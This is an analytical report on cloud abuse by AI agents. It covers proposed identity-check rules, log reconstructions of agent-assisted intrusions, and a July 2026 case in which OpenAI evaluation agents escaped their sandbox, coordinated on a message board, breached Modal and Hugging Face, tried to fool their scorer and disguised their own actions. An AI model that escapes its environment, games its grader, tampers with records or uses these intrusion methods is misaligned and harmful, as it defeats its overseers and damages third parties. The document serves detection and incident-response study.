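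Accounts like these also make older risk scores less reliable. A form completed in half a second used to suggest a bot, and bots were rarely good customers. Now it may come from a paying customer's agent, so the provider has to rely more on payment history and on what the account does next.

### Rules that would make identity checks compulsory

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. The plan stems from an order that President Trump issued in January 2021, which President Biden broadened in October 2023 to cover foreign resellers and the training of large AI models (Arnold & Porter, 2024).

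According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), the proposal would require each US provider to run a Customer Identification Program with detailed procedures for verifying and reporting foreign customers. Providers would also have to report foreign transactions that might help train large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The proposal also includes audits and civil and criminal penalties, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

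*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order that had provided part of the proposal's legal basis. India already has a broader requirement. Since 2022, it has required cloud and virtual-server companies to record customers' validated names and contact details and keep them for at least five years after a customer leaves.

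Privacy is one objection to such rules. Popular AI and Geudens argue in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age* that compulsory checks create stores of personal data for thieves to steal. Their example is the theft in November 2026 of data on about 1.2 million people in Flanders from a company that serves municipal recycling centres. The theft shows the danger of large collections of personal data, but it is weak evidence about identity checks. A provider can reduce the risk by letting a specialist verify the document and keeping only the result, much as Cloudflare relies on Stripe. This leaves fewer copies of each passport but makes the specialist a more attractive target.

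Cost matters most to small companies. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), a response to the proposal, describes the group's members as mostly small and medium-sized businesses. A hosting company with 500 customers can't spread the cost of a compliance department the way a provider with millions can. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*, the government replies that other industries already follow similar requirements. Banks do, but few of them give strangers trial accounts within minutes, as some cloud providers do. A rule that applied only above a certain amount of computing power would exempt most small customers, but it would also miss the small agents that are hardest to find.

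Resellers create a gap in these checks because the provider often doesn't deal with the final customer directly. According to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, US providers would be responsible for their foreign resellers' compliance. This would give providers a strong reason to drop careless resellers. It wouldn't deter people who resell stolen access, as in the $60-a-month model service, because they have no contract with the provider to lose.

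The most serious objection to identity checks as a way of detecting abuse is that criminals can use other people's identities. PURPLEURCHIN's operators apparently used other people's cards, and a rule limited to foreign customers gives a foreign abuser good reason to steal an American identity. Stolen identities are still harder to obtain in bulk than email addresses, and a provider that closes a fraudulent account can refuse the same document next time. Identity checks would therefore hinder an operation that needs 100,000 accounts more than an intruder who needs one.

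The proposal defines covered services broadly, including products that provide processing or storage and let customers run software of their choosing. Cloudflare's temporary accounts seem to fit that description. If the rule took effect as written, Cloudflare would probably have to find out whether a person abroad was behind an agent before letting it deploy anything. That would bring back the sign-up step that the temporary accounts removed.

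## What agent-driven intrusions with stolen credentials look like in cloud logs

An intruder with a stolen credential skips the sign-up checks, because the account's real owner has already passed them. The intruder also inherits the owner's permissions, quotas and good payment history. That leaves the control-plane log as the defender's main evidence.

### From public storage to administrator in eight minutes

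On 28 November 2025, researchers at the security company Sysdig observed an intruder taking over an AWS account. Brucato and Clark (2026) reconstructed the attack from CloudTrail logs in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*. The intruder started with an access key left in a public storage folder, among documents for an AI system. The key belonged to a user who could read much of the account and change its serverless functions but was not an administrator.

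The last column below gives AWS's default settings, because Brucato and Clark don't state which optional logs the victim had switched on.

| Time (h:min) | What the intruder did | Log category | In CloudTrail by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Took the key from public storage | File read | No |
| By 0:06 | Listed what the account contained | Listing calls | Yes |
| 0:06 | Failed to get two roles with administrator names, then took on three others | Role requests, with errors for the refusals | Yes |
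| 0:08 | Changed the code of an existing function three times and ran it | Function changes and function runs | The changes, but not the runs |
| 0:08 to 0:11 | Got a new key for an administrator | Key creation | Yes |
| 0:11 | Created another user with administrator rights | User creation and permission change | Yes |
| 0:58 to 1:51 | Called nine AI models, 13 times in all | Model calls | Yes, but not the prompts |
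| 1:00 | Created keys for two more existing users | Key creation | Yes |
| 1:05 to 1:35 | Searched stored passwords, files and databases | Listing calls and file reads | The listing, but not the file reads |
| 1:42 | Tried to launch a large GPU machine, then ran a smaller one for five minutes | Machine launches, with capacity errors | Yes |
| 1:51 | Lost access | | |

The steps that gave the intruder control all changed the account, so CloudTrail recorded them without any set-up. By default it would not have recorded the altered function running, but it would have recorded the function creating a new key for an administrator. That entry would name the function's role as the caller, so an investigator who searched only for the stolen key would miss the creation of the administrator's key.

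Sysdig counted 19 compromised identities: five users and 14 sessions in which the intruder temporarily took on a role. Several sessions used the same role, so the intruder controlled 11 distinct users and roles. The count of 19 still matters to an investigator because each session has its own name in the log and its own temporary credential.

The customer would have received the log entry for the first refused role request at about the time the intruder became an administrator, given CloudTrail's usual delay. But most of the damage, including the model calls, most of the searching and the GPU machine, came after a gap in the timeline between 0:11 and 0:58. An alert about the new administrator, arriving five minutes after the event, would have left the customer about 42 minutes to act before the first model call.

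A spending alert would not have helped, because five minutes on the GPU machine, at $32.77 an hour, cost less than $3. Brucato and Clark don't explain how anyone noticed the attack or who ended the intruder's access.

### Signs that a language model took part

CloudTrail doesn't record whether a person or an AI chose an action, so Brucato and Clark relied on what the intruder left behind. The function's new code had explanatory comments and thorough error handling, which is more care than most people take over a program they will run once. It also named the administrator whose key the intruder wanted. The first version had targeted a user called adminGH, who turned out not to be an administrator. A person or a model was therefore revising the code during the attack as results came in.

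The intruder also tried to enter accounts that didn't belong to the victim. Two were numbered 123456789012 and 210987654321, which Brucato and Clark see as typical of numbers a language model makes up. That is plausible, but 123456789012 is also a placeholder in AWS documentation, so a person who copied an example without editing it would leave the same log entry.

A script for the GPU machine tried to download code from a nonexistent GitHub page under the name of the AI company Anthropic. This is harder to explain as a human mistake, since a person who copies a link normally copies a real one.

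The intruder named one role session "claude-session", which may mean that Anthropic's model Claude was issuing the commands. But the intruder also wanted to use Claude for free, and another script was meant to create a user called "claude-bedrock-access" for that purpose, so the session name may instead describe what the intruder was trying to steal.

A language model very probably wrote some of the code. The intrusion counts as agent-driven only if an agent chose most of the steps, and that is much less certain. A person could have pasted each error message into a chatbot, run whatever it suggested and left the same log. The 47-minute gap is consistent with a person stopping to read or think, although the timeline may omit minor events.

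Speed doesn't prove that an intruder is an agent either. The intruder in the November 2025 mining campaign was about as fast, and AWS found signs of Python scripts there rather than of an agent.

### Four later cases

The incident-response firm Sygnia published a longer and more destructive case in July 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, a lone intruder got an AWS access key through a weakness in an internet-facing application. During the 72-hour attack, the intruder searched for more credentials, set up ways to get back in, copied databases and disrupted services at the same time.

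The intruder wanted to extort the victim and caused the disruption as a demonstration. It included blocking access to storage folders, scaling container services to zero and adding network rules that cut off traffic. Changes like these produce prominent control-plane log entries, and users notice the results even if nobody reads the log. Sygnia found that gaps in the victim's monitoring had helped the intruder before the disruption.

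Sygnia suspected AI on indirect evidence. Elektrine's *Sygnia*, a summary of the findings, lists scripts the attacker had created, structured reports and a lot of parallel activity. Either a team of agents or a person running several scripts and using a chatbot to write the reports would leave such traces. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1586* notes that Sygnia did not identify a model.

In Google's September case, agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) adds that the intruder was after money and that the credentials belonged to third parties. The total is a poor guide to how many decisions the agents made, because one badly protected file can contain hundreds of credentials. Still, even 2,000 credentials in six hours would be one every 11 seconds, far too fast for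 a person working by hand. If the intruder later used the credentials, the evidence would be in the third parties' logs, not in those of the organisation where the agents ran.

CyberStrikeAI is a program for running teams of attack agents. Elastic's *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds*, published in November, describes the CloudTrail record of an intrusion with CyberStrikeAI that involved eight AWS identities in four accounts. The calls in the title were one burst in an intrusion that lasted 16 days. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes earlier use of the program, based on an analysis by the security company TrendAI.

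Wiz's case involves ARTEX, the program that accounted for most of the exposed attack tools in Shadowserver's scans. In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) describe a campaign they call ARTEX-Harvester, which they link with varying confidence to activity at more than a dozen organisations. The operator tried stolen credentials, open storage folders, public sign-up pages and login services in parallel. Almost every request came through a different home or commercial internet connection, and one target received requests from more than 220 addresses.

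In the successful intrusion that McCarthy and Ramati describe in detail, the operator used stolen credentials for a code-hosting service to get a company's private code. The operator then collected secrets by abusing the system that automatically builds and deploys that code, which had access to the company's cloud. Meanwhile, the operator used a stolen service-account credential to gain full control of a container cluster.

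| Case | Way in | Duration | Scale | Degree of autonomy | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig, November 2025 | Key left in public storage | 1 hour 51 minutes | 11 distinct users and roles, 19 counting sessions | AI-written code very likely, but unclear who chose the steps | Sysdig's researchers observed it |
| Sygnia, July 2026 | Key obtained through an internet-facing application | About 72 hours | One organisation's cloud, databases and code | A person in charge, with AI or agents apparently doing much of the work | Sygnia investigated the incident |
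| Google, September 2026 | Break-in at an organisation's cloud | Under 6 hours | Thousands of third-party credentials | High, according to Google: an autonomous team of agents | Google's researchers reported it |
| CyberStrikeAI, November 2026 | Unclear | 16 days | Eight identities in four accounts | "AI-run", according to Elastic | Elastic analysed the CloudTrail record |
| ARTEX-Harvester, October to November 2026 | Stolen credentials, in the success described | About three weeks | More than a dozen organisations | Agents doing the work for an operator | Wiz's detection rules and sensor |

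Wiz could treat the attacks on separate companies as one campaign partly because the software left identifying labels in the logs. Names such as "pentest-recon" appeared in the field that identifies the client software, and the names of new resources included a task number that kept rising. To use invented numbers, if one victim's log contained task 4,100 and another's contained task 4,112 an hour later, both probably came from the same list. Wiz also compared the proxy addresses and an unusual version of boto3, AWS's Python library.

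Dekel and Fakterman (2026) likewise found in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* that agents used standard tools but left distinct traces. Such labels help investigators, but attackers can easily remove them because ARTEX is open source. A security tester hired by the company may also leave the word "pentest" in the log.

### Telling an agent from a fast script

The 56 calls in Elastic's burst came about 2.5 milliseconds apart, which is strong evidence of software but weak evidence of an agent. An agent's model has to read each result before it writes the next command, and even the fast visitor to AWS's decoy took 348 milliseconds to pick a tool. A model is therefore very unlikely to have chosen the 56 calls one at a time. A program probably sent them as a batch, and either an agent or a person could have started it.

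Legitimate software also makes rapid listing calls. Elastic's *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource* gives inventory scripts, monitoring systems and security scanners as examples.

An intruder's reaction to something unexpected is more revealing. An agent can improvise within seconds and keep doing so for hours, whereas a script can take only the branches its author foresaw, and a person can improvise but needs time to read the error and type something new.

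The visitor to the decoy improvised in this way when its attempts to copy data failed. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it also listed storage folders and users, and created scheduled jobs to keep its access. In a real account, the listing would have looked much like the early minutes of the Sysdig case.

AI Incident Database's *Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud infrastructure* summarises an intrusion on 10 May 2026 that Sysdig attributed more firmly to an agent. The attacker broke in through a flaw in marimo, a program for writing and running Python code. The agent then used stolen AWS credentials to get a login key, passed through a gateway machine and copied an internal database. Sysdig judged from the stream of commands that the agent was choosing them in real time, not running a prepared script.

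Many attacks probably combine a person's decisions with an agent's. In one that Unit 42 investigated, the attacker set the aims and told the agents to leave the victim an 80-page audit of its weaknesses. The agents worked out how to reach those aims, assessing their results and changing their plans as they went. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* separates the parts of a ransomware attack that a human typed from the parts that an agent ran in a loop. This is more useful than calling the whole attack "AI-driven" because it lets an investigator ask which decisions still needed a person.

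The best evidence comes from the attacker's own records. ARTEX's control page was open to the internet by default, and many operators left it that way, often with the default password. McCarthy and Ramati could compare both sides of one attack because the operator's logs had leaked. As with ROME, an agent's own log can show which instruction led to which command, but the victim seldom sees it.

### What a valid credential hides

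A detector for malicious programs or their traffic would have had almost nothing to examine in the Sysdig case. The intruder sent requests from outside addresses with valid keys, and AWS carried out those the keys permitted. The altered function was a short program that used AWS's own library to make ordinary administrative calls. Many companies run similar programs to manage their accounts, so a scanner would have found little to flag.

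Lists of bad addresses are not much better. Sysdig's list for its case has 18 addresses, 14 of which belong to VPN services, and the intruder used a tool that changed the address for each request. But these constant changes can be evidence of an intrusion if the defender groups requests by credential instead of by address. An employee's key may be used from an office, a home and a hotel in one week, but it is unlikely to be used from a new household every few seconds.

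Sometimes even the account making the requests is one the customer expects. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes an intruder who used credentials from an AWS account associated with Qubole, a data-processing company, between 14 and 26 October 2026. Qubole's customers had created roles that let its account work in theirs. The intruder used those roles to list resources, collect secrets, read stored files and test further credentials, much as in the Sysdig case. A single customer could easily have mistaken the first log entries for Qubole's normal work. The security company Sentra recognised the attack after finding suspicious activity in several customers' accounts.

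Some steps remain conspicuous because they change who controls the account, or because honest users rarely need them. These all appear in CloudTrail by default:

- refused requests for several roles in quick succession, especially in accounts outside the organisation
- a new key that one identity creates for another
- a new user who receives administrator rights straight away
- a code change to a function that has administrator rights
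- a check on whether prompt logging is off, followed by calls to models the customer has never used
- a network rule that opens a machine to the whole internet
- a first attempt to launch a GPU machine.

An administrator may have a good reason to do any one of these things, but the intruder in the Sysdig case did all of them within two hours.

A customer may still fail to connect the log entries. AWS describes a case of stolen access to a language model that begins with three alerts: failed identity operations in one region, console sign-ins without a second login factor, and unusual model calls in another region. Three people on different teams could each receive one of these alerts and close it as minor.

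Data theft is less conspicuous than any of the steps in the list. The intruder in the Sysdig case took internal files from storage, and CloudTrail doesn't record those reads unless the customer turns on that logging. An agent whose stolen credential already gives access to the files it wants can skip requesting roles and creating new keys and users.

Sensors become useful again once the intruder runs programs on the customer's machines. In the ARTEX-Harvester case, Wiz's sensor detected containers starting with excessive privileges and altered scripts that searched for cloud credentials. None of the rules that caught the campaign required evidence that an AI agent was involved.

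### How far the case reports can be trusted

Every case in the table comes from a company that sells detection tools, investigations or both. These companies gain customers if readers believe that AI has made attacks too fast for people to handle. Two of the five also have the same owner, since Google bought Wiz, and McCarthy and Ramati call Google's threat researchers internal partners.

That doesn't make their facts wrong. Brucato and Clark published the intruder's code, addresses and timeline, so other investigators can check much of their reasoning. Their text is slightly inconsistent with their timeline. It lists sysadmin and netadmin among the roles the intruder failed to get, but the timeline shows the intruder getting both.

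The commercial interest probably has more effect on which numbers reach the headline. The eight-minute and 141-millisecond figures each describe the fastest part of a much longer attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) uses the phrase "machine-speed intrusions", which fits a burst of calls better than it fits an intruder who stayed for 16 days. Infosecurity Magazine also repeats an expert's estimate that the 72-hour attack Sygnia reported would have taken weeks without AI, but nobody has a matching attack without AI to compare it with.

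Other outlets also tend to drop the original caution when they repeat a case. Brucato and Clark wrote that several indicators "suggest" the use of language models. OECD's *AI-Assisted Attack Breaches AWS Cloud in Under 10 Minutes* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary, states this as fact. OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* states that Sygnia's attacker successfully extorted the victim, while the AI Incident Database mentions only disruption as leverage for extortion. A reader who counts articles may think several investigators confirmed a case when all the articles rely on one company's report.

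Victims' own disclosures are harder to dismiss as marketing, because few companies want to announce a break-in. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine AI development platforms that disclosed incidents in October 2026. By 23 November, Wiz had counted 20 more related incidents, and requests for its investigators had tripled. The rise in break-ins therefore looks real. The evidence that agents caused all of them is weaker, because Wiz itself connected the incidents. Three companies added to the list in early November had not yet shared any technical evidence.

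The published cases also over-represent careless attackers. McCarthy and Ramati call the ARTEX attacks "far from stealthy", and in many of them the agents guessed passwords in bulk, tried every page they could find and labelled their own work. Investigators would be much less likely to notice an agent that made one unremarkable request an hour, so these cases don't show that agents in general are noisy.

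Failed attacks are missing too, because a company that blocks an intruder has little reason to publicize it. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an exception, in which Perplexity, an AI search company, blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for AWS credentials. Related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies. These three cases can't show how often such attacks fail, because nobody knows how many other companies the attackers tried.

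Some cases will never become public because the evidence expires first. If the victim in the Sysdig case had relied on AWS's free 90-day history and discovered the intrusion in March 2026, the entries from 28 November would already be gone.

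## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and who noticed it

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is much better documented than most of the intrusions with stolen credentials, for which the public has only one security company's account of one victim's logs. Hugging Face and the company whose agents broke in have both published reconstructions, and the cloud platform the agents attacked from has issued a short statement.

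The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was running them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access and got software packages from Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package server.

According to OpenAI, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that server to reach the internet, took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, and uploaded datasets to Hugging Face that caused its servers to expose secrets and run commands.

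The table combines OpenAI's technical report with the timeline that Hugging Face published in late July. The daily counts of the agents' actions come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Date (2026, UTC) | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Became administrators of OpenAI's package server and swept ports in the research network | OpenAI's monitoring flagged the sweep on 27 June, and responders let the evaluation continue |
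| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package server until it failed | An alert on 5 July led responders to the break-in, and they took the server offline |
| 8 July | Reached the internet through the rebuilt server | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 9 July | Took over the application on Modal (3,779 actions) | No public record of an alert |
| 10 July | Found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials (1,135 actions) | No public record of an alert |
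| 11 July | Took secrets from Hugging Face's servers, then ran commands on them (7,677 actions) | Hugging Face's detectors produced signals during the intrusion, at times it has not specified in its disclosure |
| 12 July | Moved through the internal network and reached source code (3,892 actions) | As above |
| 13 July | Copied out source code and other data (1,130 actions) | Hugging Face cut off access |
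| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual identity calls, and responders began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | | The two companies connected their investigations |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role |

### What OpenAI saw before the break-in

OpenAI had evidence of the problem more than six weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face. In May, agents in training runs discovered that they could leave notes for one another on the package server. One wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the server this way and other instances of agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI doesn't mention any security response at that point.

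The monitoring tool caught the port sweep on 27 June, a classic sign of an intrusion. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to stop.

OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. A likely reason is that agents in a hacking test are expected to do suspicious things. But each ExploitGym task gives the agent a particular program to attack, and sweeping OpenAI's research network was not part of the task.

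Responders reacted more strongly to the alert on 5 July, which followed the outage. They found an unauthorised administrator account and add-ons that let the agents run commands on the server. They shut the server down, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version that blocked the flaws they knew about. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and an agent reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

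The responders had fixed the server but had not changed what drove the agents to attack it. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that rarely give up and have no legitimate way to finish a task will keep trying other routes, and the rebuilt server still had flaws they could find.

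OpenAI reports no further alert until 19 July. Its network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, so there was at least one useful signal. But an evaluation with tens of thousands of agents may have produced many such blocked attempts.

OpenAI has a monitor that reads models' written reasoning, and it has since extended this monitor to training runs and evaluations of its most capable models. It believes the monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the estimate in hindsight and doesn't give a false-positive rate. A page also might not have led OpenAI to stop the run, since its responders had already seen the message board and let the run continue.

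### What Modal has disclosed

Modal is a serverless platform that runs customers' code in containers and sandboxes. One customer had published an application that compiled and ran code for anyone on the internet without requiring a credential. The customer had labelled it CyberGym, after a security benchmark, but it had an opening that the original CyberGym software does not have. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that the public does not know who the customer is.

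Modal states that the intruder's code ran inside that customer's own container and never crossed the boundary of the sandbox. It also states that:

- the intrusion affected no other customer's work
- sandboxes never accept unauthenticated traffic by default, so a customer has to choose this
- customers can use Modal's authentication, network and monitoring controls to protect their applications.

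OpenAI likewise found that the underlying platform was not compromised. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face edited its timeline to make the same point. The accounts therefore agree that this was a break-in at a customer's application. Who should have secured that application is a question of shared responsibility.

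The public evidence doesn't establish whether Modal noticed the activity itself. Modal could have spotted the traffic on the first day or heard about it weeks later. Its statement doesn't mention an alert, a complaint or the date it learned of the activity. On 28 July, two weeks after the attack ended, Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Seetharaman, Satter and Cai of Reuters that the customer had left the application open. *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that Modal was "aware" of this. OpenAI also promised on 28 July to notify the owners of the services its agents had used, but Modal may already have known from Hugging Face or from its own records.

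The agents' code would not have stood out in an application built to run unknown programs, but their network traffic was more unusual. OpenAI found that they used the container to relay requests to other companies' services, open short-lived tunnels and send results through public text-sharing sites. On 12 July, they connected the container to Hugging Face's private network. Programs submitted to a code-testing service rarely need to do any of this.

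Modal recommends that customers restrict outgoing traffic from anything they expose to the internet. If this customer had done so, the application would have been far less useful as a base. The customer could also have noticed the traffic, but no public source gives the customer's side.

Modal's logs might also settle a disagreement between Hugging Face and OpenAI about when the agents first ran code in the container, which would matter to a provider looking for the first sign of abuse. Hugging Face's timeline has the agents running commands with full control of the container at 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI puts the first code execution there at 08:30 and the first confirmed full control at 11:34.

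### An alert that didn't page anyone

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a detection system that uses language models to separate real signals from everyday noise in security telemetry. The company says that correlating several signals exposed the attack. The disclosure mentions no alert from a cloud provider, although the company's servers ran in several public clouds.

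Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* and Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* both say the system combined evidence from sensors and logs into a recognisable picture of the attack, but failed to raise the alert's severity and page the on-call team. Noze, working from the same timeline, concludes instead that no person or system connected the signals while the attack was under way.

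Hatagale's version fits Hugging Face's disclosure better. The company says that correlation flagged the compromise, and its announced fixes include paging someone within minutes of a serious alert on any day of the week. The mention of the day is probably significant because 11 July was a Saturday.

The disclosure came out on a Thursday and dates the detection to "earlier this week", which would fit Monday 13 July, the day Hugging Face cut off access. It doesn't give the time of the first alert. The agents took the first secrets at 04:38 on Saturday, and their last recovered action was at 14:14 on Monday, almost 58 hours later. If the alert appeared on Saturday afternoon, the detector worked well and the paging rule delayed the response for most of the weekend, but if it appeared on Monday morning, the detector was slow too.

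A fast response on Saturday could have prevented much of the damage. The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 that day. According to noze, they obtained a credential with administrator rights over several groups of servers at 22:43. A responder who was paged within the first few hours would have had time to isolate the affected servers before then.

### Thousands of actions, and a few loud ones

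Hugging Face says the attack was hard to follow because thousands of failed attempts hid the path that worked, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Hatagale counts only 56 actions that copied data out, or 0.3% of the total.

The total of about 17,600 actions is a count of what the agents did, and it can't show how many of those actions Hugging Face's monitoring recorded at the time. Investigators produced the total by retrieving the agents' own logs from the application on Modal and matching them with Hugging Face's records, according to the company's description reproduced in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. More than a quarter of the actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's servers.

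Some of the failed attempts should also have been easy to notice. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations on its stores of credentials and keys. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agents made every destructive cloud request as a dry run, the same kind of test that the intruder in the November 2025 mining campaign used. A server that processes datasets has little reason to test whether it could delete cloud resources, so even one such request is worth investigating.

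The agents had compressed and encrypted much of their data, which made the investigation harder, and according to noze, an ordinary text search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours. The company says this work would usually take days. SANS's *SEC536* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't tell leftover benchmark code from real rootkits.

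That delay affected the reconstruction more than the containment. Tech Trenches dates containment to 16 July, but noze and Dubach both date it to 13 July, which matches the date of the last recovered action.

### A command channel on the victim's own site

The agents sent many of their instructions to the compromised servers through Hugging Face itself. According to OpenAI, the agents installed a small program on the servers. Every five seconds, it fetched a file of commands from a public Hugging Face dataset, ran any new ones and uploaded the results to the same dataset, so the agents did not have to contact the servers directly.

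A check every five seconds is 17,280 checks a day from one server. OpenAI found that its agents ran code on 41 of these servers, and if all of them had used the program for a full day, they would have made about 700,000 requests. Beacon detectors look for this kind of fixed timer. But the servers' normal work was to fetch datasets from Hugging Face, so a tool that grouped traffic by destination would have mixed these requests with legitimate ones. The tool would have had to count requests for each dataset separately to find one that a server was fetching repeatedly.

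Hugging Face had an advantage over most victims of this method because it owned both ends of the channel, so its records could show which server was fetching the file and which user account had published it. The agents had found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset on the site. Hugging Face could have disabled those accounts before anyone misused them if it had automatically searched for exposed credentials.

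The company could see only its own end of the rest of the channel. Noze lists more than a hundred single-use addresses at a service that records incoming web requests, along with sites for sharing text and files. Blocklists would have been little help, as with other command channels on public services.

A rule based on the server's job would have had a better chance. A server that converts datasets should contact fairly few places, and a text-sharing site is unlikely to be one of them. It should also rarely start a command shell, look up its own cloud credentials or join the company's private network as a new device. The agents did all of this during the weekend, and sensors on the servers could have recorded several of these actions.

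### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't yet know that the intrusion came from its own evaluation.

OpenAI found out because of a second break-in. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found keys that the earlier agents had left in the package server's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. At 12:03, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls by roles belonging to the package server. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors.

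The responders then found Hugging Face credentials in an account at another company, where the agents had stored stolen material. When OpenAI reported the credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server, and the same storage account, in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, names the already revoked credentials as a favourite detail of the story.

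Two groups of investigators, not a detector, made this connection by comparing evidence a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Reuters had reported in July that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI. OpenAI replied that the reporting contained inaccuracies but didn't elaborate. OpenAI later confirmed in its own report that it had learned of its role after containment, and Hugging Face had already written on 16 July that it had informed law enforcement.

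### Hundreds of agents instead of one

Early accounts described the intruder as a single agent. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined OpenAI's records. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

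The mistake was understandable, because Hugging Face saw commands arriving through shared channels and recovered logs from a shared base, so many agents could look like one very persistent intruder. Inside OpenAI, the attack was spread over hundreds of separate runs. The 17,600 recovered actions average only about 25 for each of the 700 agents, so a reviewer who read one run at a time could easily have missed how large the campaign was. Only the message board showed most of the campaign in one place.

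Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The usual explanation, which Hugging Face believed, was that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their tasks. Many agents had already worked out how to produce the secret codes that proved success, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the codes.

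That belief led the agents to tamper with the records of their own work. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two findings may concern different records, but the difference matters for any monitor that relies on a transcript to show which command actually ran. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning.

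The three researchers who conducted the investigation spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say they noted any important removals. They did not examine how OpenAI responded to its alerts, so the account of what responders knew on 27 June and 5 July comes from OpenAI alone.

### Visibility, interpretation and escalation

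The clearest failures to see what the agents were doing came between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI wasn't routinely monitoring its research agents' reasoning, and their internet traffic left through a server meant for fetching things from outside. At Hugging Face, encryption hid what the agents were sending, but the company had enough other signals to recognise an attack. Modal hasn't said what it saw, so its case can't be classified yet.

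OpenAI's monitoring worked, and responders correctly identified the evaluation, the message board and the route into the network, but on 27 June they wrongly judged the activity acceptable. More telemetry would probably not have changed their minds, because they already had the important facts two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. A rule that any evaluation must stop when it leaves its assigned environment would have removed the need for that judgement.

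The responders on 5 July misinterpreted the break-in, treating it mainly as a flaw in the package server, which they repaired quickly. One team had seen the message board in May and others had seen it in June, but this was not properly escalated, and the people in charge of incident response did not know about the board or understand its importance. If they had, they would have had a much stronger reason to keep the evaluation switched off.

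If Hatagale's account is right, Hugging Face's delay was a failure to escalate. This is the easiest of these failures to fix, because the company already had the detector, the evidence and people on call. The new paging rule still depends on the system rating the next attack as high severity, and it did not rate this one that way.

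## Would existing detectors catch an AI agent?

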